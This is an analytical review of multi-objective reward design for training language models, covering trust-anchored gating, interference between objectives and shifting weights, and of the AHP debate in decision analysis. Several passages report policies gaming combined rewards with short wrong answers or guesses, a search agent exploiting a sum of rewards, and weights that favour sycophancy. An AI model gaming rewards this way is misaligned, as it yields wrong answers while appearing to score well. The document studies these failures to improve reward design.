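### Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct

The team's remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the secondary reward only when the response earns the primary one. With $c$ for correctness and $b$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R = c\,\frac{1 + \lambda b}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, as in the main experiments, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. The team proves that the simple policy then learns to make serious attempts from any starting point, as long as attempts sometimes succeed and guesses don't always earn both rewards.

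On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, this gave the 0.581 in the table, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum. The answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone. The exact value of $\lambda$ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 4.

Even with the gate, the policy has an incentive to try shorter solutions, some of which fail. With Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of the final responses were short and wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B and a brevity reward, the gated model's accuracy was 0.627, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone and between 0.55 and 0.62 for the plain sum. So where the sum doesn't collapse, the gate's advantage can be small. *What Broke & Why* gave similar advice after a search agent exploited a sum of rewards.

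A gate requires someone to decide which reward is primary. To decide, the team trains one copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They measure how far each copy has drifted by how improbable its responses are under the original model, then choose the reward whose copy drifted least. They expect a reward with an easy shortcut to pull the model towards strange responses. The copies trained on the secondary reward drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so correctness became the primary reward every time.

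The test is a useful warning about shortcuts, but it seems a poor way to set priorities. If nearly every response is already polite, a politeness reward gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from. The copy trained on it would barely drift, so the test would make politeness the primary reward. The team acknowledges that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants, and that the method doesn't handle several primary rewards. Developers usually know whether they care more about correctness or brevity, and can use the test to find out which rewards need a gate.

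### Interference without a complete collapse

Training can also damage one quality more gradually. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine existing methods for balancing several objectives and a new one of their own. Five of the existing methods combine the rewards, and four combine the updates that each reward would produce. The experiments covered nine models and six datasets, but not every combination of them.

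On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the rewards were for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang count a run as interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another improves. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all of them.

To check that the other rewards were responsible, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it on all three rewards with equal weights. Its answers averaged 505 tokens with the accuracy reward alone and 113 with all three. Each result is an average over three runs, so this is good evidence that combining the rewards caused most of the loss in accuracy. Training on the combined rewards still raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 0.020.

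Interference depended more on the model than on the method of combining rewards. All but one of the 19 cases came from two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while on Qwen3-1.7B only the plain weighted sum interfered. At larger sizes, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. The design of the conciseness reward probably made interference more likely. A response received the reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold kept falling as responses got shorter. When trained on that reward alone, the model ended up writing responses of two tokens.

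Lu and Jiang also derive a condition for when an objective improves. For a small update of size $\epsilon$, the change in the average score on criterion $m$ is approximately

$$\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big],$$

where $r_m$ is the criterion's score, $s$ is the combined reward, and the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. Accuracy improves if the responses with higher combined rewards tend to be the more accurate ones. Because the covariance depends on what the policy currently writes, its sign can change during training.

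But the condition didn't predict the main result. On MATH-500 the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell. Lu and Jiang say this is because the condition describes only one step. But steps that each raise accuracy can't add up to a fall, so the real updates must differ from those in the formula. The formula assumes each response's probability can change separately, whereas a network that learns to write less on one prompt probably writes less on all of them.

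### Do shifting weights still express the priorities?

If the rewards cause different problems at different times, a natural response is to change the weights during training. The usual reason, given in *APEX* (2026) for image generation, is that some objectives stop improving early and gain less from continued emphasis. This departs from value theory, where a weight changes only if the value of a swing changes.

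Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a criterion's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried on MATH-500, accuracy's share of the weight grew from 33% to 74%. Final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 under fixed equal weights, but conciseness was 0.859, compared with 0.959. The loss is slightly larger than the gain under the equal weights that the run started with. The result is better only for a developer who values accuracy more than those weights implied, and who could have given accuracy a higher weight from the start.

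Training weights don't have to match a developer's priorities, though. Lu and Jiang also tried several sets of fixed weights on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Equal weights gave scores of 0.715 for helpfulness (measured crudely, by word count) and 0.693 for following instructions. Weights of 55% for helpfulness, 25% for instructions and 20% for conciseness raised helpfulness to 0.993 and lowered instruction following to 0.612, for a higher total. Conciseness also rose. So someone who valued the three equally would have done better to train with unequal weights. A developer should keep the weights that represent its priorities fixed and use them to compare different training weights.

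*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that nearly every response earns gets little weight. Developers can multiply these weights by their own priorities. In four comparisons on tool calling, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

Multiplying the method's own weights by the priorities doesn't preserve the priorities. Suppose safety has a priority of 3 and style a priority of 1, and 98% of responses pass on safety and 50% on style. The method's own weights for safety and style are then in the ratio of 0.14 to 1, and multiplying by the priorities changes the ratio to 0.43 to 1. A safety failure therefore lowers the combined reward less than half as much as a style failure.

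The method can also favour the wrong reward early in training. In the first brevity experiment, 2.4% of the untrained model's answers were short and 6.8% were correct. The formula would have given brevity 63% of the weight because short answers were rarer. That weight would have fallen once short answers became common, but the constrained runs suggest the change might have come too late.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits how far the weights can shift. Its rubrics for medical questions sort criteria into four levels, from nice-to-have to contraindication. After each stage of training, criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight and the others lose it. A criterion's weight can change by at most a factor equal to the smallest ratio between neighbouring levels. If the levels had weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could more than double or fall below half. Another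 rule keeps the levels in order, but only among criteria of the same type, where the type records how a criterion changes if one fact in the prompt changes. A nice-to-have item of one type could therefore outweigh a should-have item of another. Even where the order holds, the rates of exchange can change, so an item that was worth four times as much as another could end up worth only slightly more.

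On HealthBench-Hard with Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0, compared with 10.6 for GRPO with a fixed rubric. The shifting weights account for only part of that gain, because the method also rewrites unclear criteria and checks the evidence for each mark. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 13.3 without any of these additions. Each score comes from a single run.

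When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They suggest that the sequence of changes matters. The final weights are therefore a poor record of what is important in a medical answer, since they partly reflect what one policy was still getting wrong at the end of one run. Raising a weight also helps only if the judge can tell whether the criterion has been met. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for it 82% of the time.

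Saving several versions of the policy during training and scoring each with the original priorities may help as much as changing the weights. In Lu and Jiang's equal-weight runs, accuracy peaked at about 0.51, while COVER finished at 0.435. Picking the peak afterwards overstates accuracy a little, and the answers at that point were probably longer. The combined reward may keep rising after accuracy starts to fall, but a developer who tracks each criterion separately can see the peak and decide whether the added accuracy justifies the longer answers.

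## How sound are the decision-analysis methods themselves?

Decision analysis is meant to help with questions such as whether extra accuracy justifies longer answers. But decision analysts disagree about which of their methods to trust, and some of their sharpest arguments have been about the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

### Dyer's argument

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that the rankings AHP produces are arbitrary. The argument goes like this:

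1. AHP assumes that people can judge the weights of the criteria without reference to the options.
2. AHP rescales the options' scores on each criterion to add up to 1, so the correct weight for a criterion depends on which options are on the list.
3. Weights that people judge without reference to the options are therefore correct only by luck, and so are the rankings.

Saaty, who invented AHP, accepts the assumption in step 1. His *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1991) describes a hierarchy in which the elements of each level are independent of those in the levels below. Dyer adds that nearly all published applications relied on this assumption.

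Step 2 is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Suppose someone choosing a sales job cares only about total pay, in thousands of dollars:

| Job | Salary | Commission | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| b | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| c | 10 | 80 | 90 |

AHP scores each job by its share of the total salary and commission on offer, so the right weights depend on which jobs are on the list. Suppose job a pays 60 in salary and 10 in commission, and job b pays 20 and 30. If the two criteria get equal weight because a dollar of each is worth the same, AHP scores the jobs equally, although a pays more. The right weights are 2/3 and 1/3, because the two jobs together offer 80 in salary and 40 in commission. Adding job c, which pays 10 in salary and 80 in commission, changes these totals to 90 and 120, and the right weights to 3/7 and 4/7. With the old weights, a would beat c by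 0.47 to 0.30, although c pays 90 in total and a pays 70.

"Arbitrary" is a little strong, because people who have the options in mind when they judge importance may allow for the totals without noticing. But the studies of range sensitivity found that people who rate importance directly hardly adjust their weights to the options.

*Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Holder, 1990) discusses a real case in which Roper-Lowe and Sharp used AHP to choose a computer operating system for British Airways. They collected the comparisons of criteria separately from the comparisons of systems, and not necessarily from the same people. One system finished slightly ahead of another. Holder calculated that without the third candidate, these two would have swapped places, with scores of 0.68 and 0.62. Roper-Lowe and Sharp knew about rank reversal and had tried to prevent it by dividing each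 score by the best one. That doesn't help in the job example either, where a and b still tie under equal weights.

### The proposed repair

Dyer proposed combining AHP with multi-attribute utility theory, the version of value theory that also covers uncertain outcomes. People can still compare criteria in pairs, but the weights and the scores must refer to the same range of options. This amounts to swing weighting with AHP's arithmetic. In the job example, salary ranges from 10 to 60 and commission from 10 to 80. The ranges are worth 50 and 70, so the weights are 5/12 and 7/12. If each score runs from 0 to 1 over its range, the weighted totals are 0.58 for c, 0.42 for a and 0.25 for b, and the gaps between them are proportional to the gaps in pay.

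In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty calls it a strange recipe to switch from AHP weights to utility scores at the bottom of the hierarchy, because the weights are ratios and utility scores have no natural zero. He also quotes Keeney and Raiffa's warning that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 don't make one attribute three times as important as another.

Neither objection seems to undermine the repair. Ratios of differences between utility scores are meaningful, just as a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 even though 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Keeney and Raiffa's warning is about importance in general, whereas Dyer's weights compare two stated ranges. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997) similarly argue in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that AHP's pairwise comparisons should be understood as comparisons of preference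 differences.

### What the replies answer

Much of Saaty's reply consists of more cases like the hat buyer's, in which people's preferences do reverse. In one, shoppers prefer a $150 product to a similar one at $300. When the seller adds a third at $1,000, the $300 product looks like better value, and they switch to it. This is a fair objection to utility theory as a description of shoppers, but it doesn't answer Dyer, because nobody's preferences change in a case like the jobs. A developer also wouldn't want a reward whose ranking of two options could be reversed this way by adding a third.

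Saaty also reports an exercise at a conference in Portugal, where Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics asked four groups to rank 19 toasters in under two hours. Only the AHP group finished, and four of its top five matched the ranking in the consumer magazine *Which?*. This is decent evidence that AHP is quick to use, but weaker evidence that its weights are correct, because the magazine's ranking also depends on how its testers weighted a toaster's qualities.

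AHP's defenders have conceded a good deal on the central point. Saaty and colleagues write that when all scores are in the same unit, each criterion's weight must be its share of the total. In the job example, these are the weights that change when c is added. *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 2003) recommends dividing by the best score instead of the sum when the criteria don't depend on the options. So Saaty no longer recommends the combination that Dyer attacked, independent weights with scores that add up to 1. But the correct weights still depend on the options when scores are divided by the best score. In the job example, their ratio is 60 to 30 before c is added and 60 to 80 afterwards.

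A more complete answer lets the weights depend explicitly on the options. Saaty's *Axiomatic Foundation of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1986) treats hierarchies as a special case of systems with feedback, which allow such dependence. For each job, the person would also judge how much salary contributes relative to commission, a ratio of 6 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/8 for c. Solving both sets of judgments together gives weights of 3/7 and 4/7 and ranks the jobs by pay. This works only because the person can compare a dollar of salary with a dollar of commission. Someone who could do the same for accuracy and clarity would already have the exchange rate that the weights were supposed to provide. With 16 responses and four criteria, the method also requires 96 extra judgments for every prompt.

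Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas replied to Dyer in the same year, arguing that multi-attribute utility theory also allows rank reversals. That is true if the analyst rescales the scores whenever the list changes and keeps the old weights, but not if the scales are fixed. They also rejected utility theory as the standard for judging AHP. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri write in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement* that Harker, Vargas and Saaty all base AHP on the theory of measurement instead. This explains why AHP doesn't have to satisfy every axiom of utility theory, but not why it ranks the jobs wrongly, since dollars are easy to measure.

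Pérez (1995), in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, argues that rank reversal doesn't by itself invalidate AHP, but does require analysts to identify the situations that suit the method. The paper's keywords include multi-district proportional elections, which seem a good example of such a situation. Suppose party A wins 12 of 18 seats in one district and 6 of 16 in another, while party B wins the rest, so A leads by 18 to 16. A new party then wins half the votes in the first district, all from people who hadn't voted before. A now has 6 seats there and B has 3, so B leads overall by 13 to 12. Neither A nor B lost any votes, but the reversal is legitimate because each district has a fixed number of seats.

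AHP's original arithmetic therefore suits problems in which every criterion has a fixed amount to divide among the options. Reward scores don't work this way, because one response's accuracy doesn't reduce another's. Training does divide a fixed total of probability among responses, but that doesn't require each criterion to have a fixed total of its own.

### Are people's ratios really ratios?

If someone says that accuracy is three times as important as clarity, AHP treats the 3 as the ratio of the two weights, apart from random error. Bernasconi and colleagues tested this assumption using questions with known answers. They asked 69 economics students in Italy to compare five cities in pairs and say how many times farther from Milan one was than the other. The answers had to be whole numbers from 1 to 9, and students earned more for better estimates.

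Venice is about twice as far from Milan as Turin is, and Rome about twice as far as Venice. Someone who answers 2 and 2 for these pairs should therefore answer 4 for Rome and Turin. Earlier experiments on loudness had found that people's ratios don't multiply this way, although the order didn't matter: doubling and then tripling gave the same result as tripling and then doubling. To allow for such distortion, Bernasconi and colleagues fitted this formula to each student's answers:

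$$\ln a_{ij} = z_{ij} + \beta\, z_{ij}^3 + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = \ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the answer, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the distances as the student perceives them, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error, and $\beta$ measures the distortion. AHP assumes that $\beta$ is zero. If it were −0.05, a student would report a ratio of 2 as 1.97, a ratio of 4 as 3.5, and a ratio of 7 as 4.8 (before rounding).

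For 47 of the 69 students, the team could reject a $\beta$ of zero at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four such results. Most students underestimated the ratios, and by more when the ratios were larger. The restriction to whole numbers probably doesn't explain this underestimation, because a similar experiment that allowed any number gave similar results.

The distortion also caused most of the inconsistency. Removing the estimated random errors from the answers made the matrices only a little more consistent. A high consistency ratio may therefore come from how a person uses numbers, in which case more careful answers won't fix it. Each student gave only ten answers, so the individual curves are rough, but the overall pattern is clear.

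Other distortions, like any consistent bias, leave the consistency ratio at zero. If a person reported the square root of every true ratio, the answers would be 1.41, 1.41 and 2 for the three pairs above. These answers agree perfectly, but the resulting weights would be too close together, so a developer who underestimates ratios this way gives minor criteria too much weight. Asking only which criterion matters more, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids this distortion but doesn't show how much more it matters. When a language model supplies the ratios, a developer can first test it on quantities with known answers, such as distances.

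Holder questions the best evidence for AHP's ratios. In an experiment that Saaty described, children standing beside a floodlight compared the brightness of four chairs at different distances. The weights from their comparisons were close to those predicted by the inverse square law. Holder objects that the light also has to travel back from the chairs, so brightness should fall with something closer to the fourth power of distance. This objection seems wrong if the children judged how bright the surfaces looked. A distant chair sends less light to the eye but also looks smaller, and the two effects cancel.

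Holder's other objections are better. The eye's response is unlikely to be proportional to light intensity. The farthest chair was about three times as far away as the nearest, so the inverse square law predicted a largest intensity ratio of about 9, the top of Saaty's scale. If the farthest chair had been four times as far away, the right answer would have been 16, which is above the scale's maximum. Holder concludes that the experiment shows little more than that AHP ranked the chairs correctly.

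In one of the other checks that Saaty and colleagues offer, Vargas, a co-author, compared the populations of seven Spanish cities in pairs. The resulting estimate of each city's share of the total was within about half a percentage point of the true share. But Vargas was only one expert and may have known the figures. Saaty and colleagues accept that validation is much harder when the criteria are intangible, which is when people most need help with weights.

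The numbers behind the verbal scale are open to question too. Two steps of "moderately more important" multiply to 9, which is "extremely more important", and Holder points out that this isn't what the words mean. Holder would use equal multiplicative steps instead, so that two moderate steps make a strong one. If the scale still ended at 9, "moderately" would stand for 1.7 and "strongly" for 3. The developer who judged accuracy moderately more important than clarity and strongly more important than brevity would then give accuracy a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.65. Saaty and colleagues reply that people who propose other scales haven't shown that they work better. That is a reasonable request for judgments about chairs and cities, which can be checked against measurements, but nobody can check judgments of importance that way.

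### Choosing a method is a multi-criteria problem

A developer who gives up on AHP still has to choose among dozens of other methods. In 1989, Evangelos Triantaphyllou and a colleague described a "decision-making paradox". They compared the weighted sum, the weighted product and two versions of AHP on two criteria. The first was whether a method agrees with the weighted sum when all scores are in the same unit. The second was whether the best option stays best when a worse option replaces one of its rivals. They needed a decision method to combine the two criteria, so they tried each of the four in turn. Each time, a method other than the one they were using came out best.

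The paradox arises only when every method does worse than some rival on at least one test. If one method did at least as well as the others on every test, we could choose it under any reasonable rule. Someone also has to choose the tests. Agreement with the weighted sum is a good test for adding up dollars, but a bad one when a response's value is its accuracy multiplied by its clarity.

Different methods can largely agree on the best option while disagreeing more about the order of the rest. Pereira, Basilio and Santos (2024), in *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model*, ranked seven materials for a liquid-nitrogen tank on seven properties, such as toughness and density. They applied 31 methods to the same scores and weights, and added two rankings from earlier papers. One type of stainless steel came first in 29 of the 33 rankings, and a titanium alloy came first in the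 other four. A nickel alloy beat a second stainless steel in 22 rankings and lost to it in 11, and one aluminium alloy finished anywhere from second to last. The most common complete order appeared only 11 times.

The 33 rankings aren't independent, since many of the methods are closely related to the weighted sum. Some of the disagreement may also be due to error. The VIKOR method, which scores options by their weighted distances from the best value on each property, ranked the winning steel sixth. But the standard VIKOR formula ranks that steel first when applied to the published data. The steel has both the smallest total distance and the smallest maximum distance, so it ranks first however the analyst balances the two. The sixth place therefore probably comes from the software or its settings.

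The methods agree on the best material, which is reassuring for an engineer who needs only one. But training a policy uses the whole ranking, so disagreement about the middle ranks would change what the policy learns.

### Can outside tests settle it?

Reward design has an advantage over most decision analysis because a developer can train a policy with each of several rules and compare the results, whereas a city can't build a power station on each of four sites. The developer can also check each rule against human preferences that nobody used to set its weights. This test avoids the question that causes Dyer's problem, because people who compare two complete responses don't have to say how important accuracy is in general.

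Such tests can certainly reject a bad rule. Nobody needs a theory of weights to see that nine-token guesses are poor answers to hard mathematics problems. Sometimes a test can also choose between two rules without weighing anything. In the experiment on medical rubrics, grouping the items beat the weighted sum on both coverage and appropriateness, so a developer who cares about those two measures should prefer the groups, whatever the balance between them. (Each measure is itself an average over many items, so this still relies on the weights inside it.)

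Other comparisons need a judgment. Compared with the untrained model, training with the full ProRubric method raised coverage but lowered appropriateness. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how many points of coverage make up for losing one point of appropriateness. A benchmark that combined the two into a single score would give an answer, but only because its designers had already chosen that number.

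An overall preference label has the same problem. Suppose a developer tests two rules on 1,000 pairs of responses. The rules agree on 800 pairs, and both match the raters on 720 of them. In the other 200 pairs, one response is more accurate and the other is clearer. Rule A picks the accurate response and rule B picks the clear one. If the raters choose the clear response in 120 of these pairs, rule B matches them on 84% of all pairs and rule A on 80%. If specialists label the same pairs and choose the accurate response in 120 of them, rule A wins by the same margin. The result depends entirely on how the raters weigh accuracy against clarity. They may prefer the clear response because they value clarity more, or because they missed the errors.

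Testing a rule on held-out labels shows whether it predicts new choices by the same raters, but not whether those choices are good. For example, the weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy, yet they would probably have predicted further rankings by Gemma well.

The same objection applies to any human judgment about trade-offs, including swing weights, and it isn't a reason to stop testing. If the raters are the model's intended users and understand what they are reading, the developer may want exactly their way of weighing the criteria. A general pool of raters could be suitable for judging a chatbot's tone but not for judging drug doses.

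The developer can make the test more informative by reporting results for the disputed pairs separately, since the 720 easy matches don't help show which rule is better. Raters can also see a specialist's list of the errors in each response before choosing between the disputed pairs' responses. If they still prefer the clear response, they are at least knowingly accepting its errors in exchange for clarity. A change of mind would mean that their original labels depended on which errors they had noticed.
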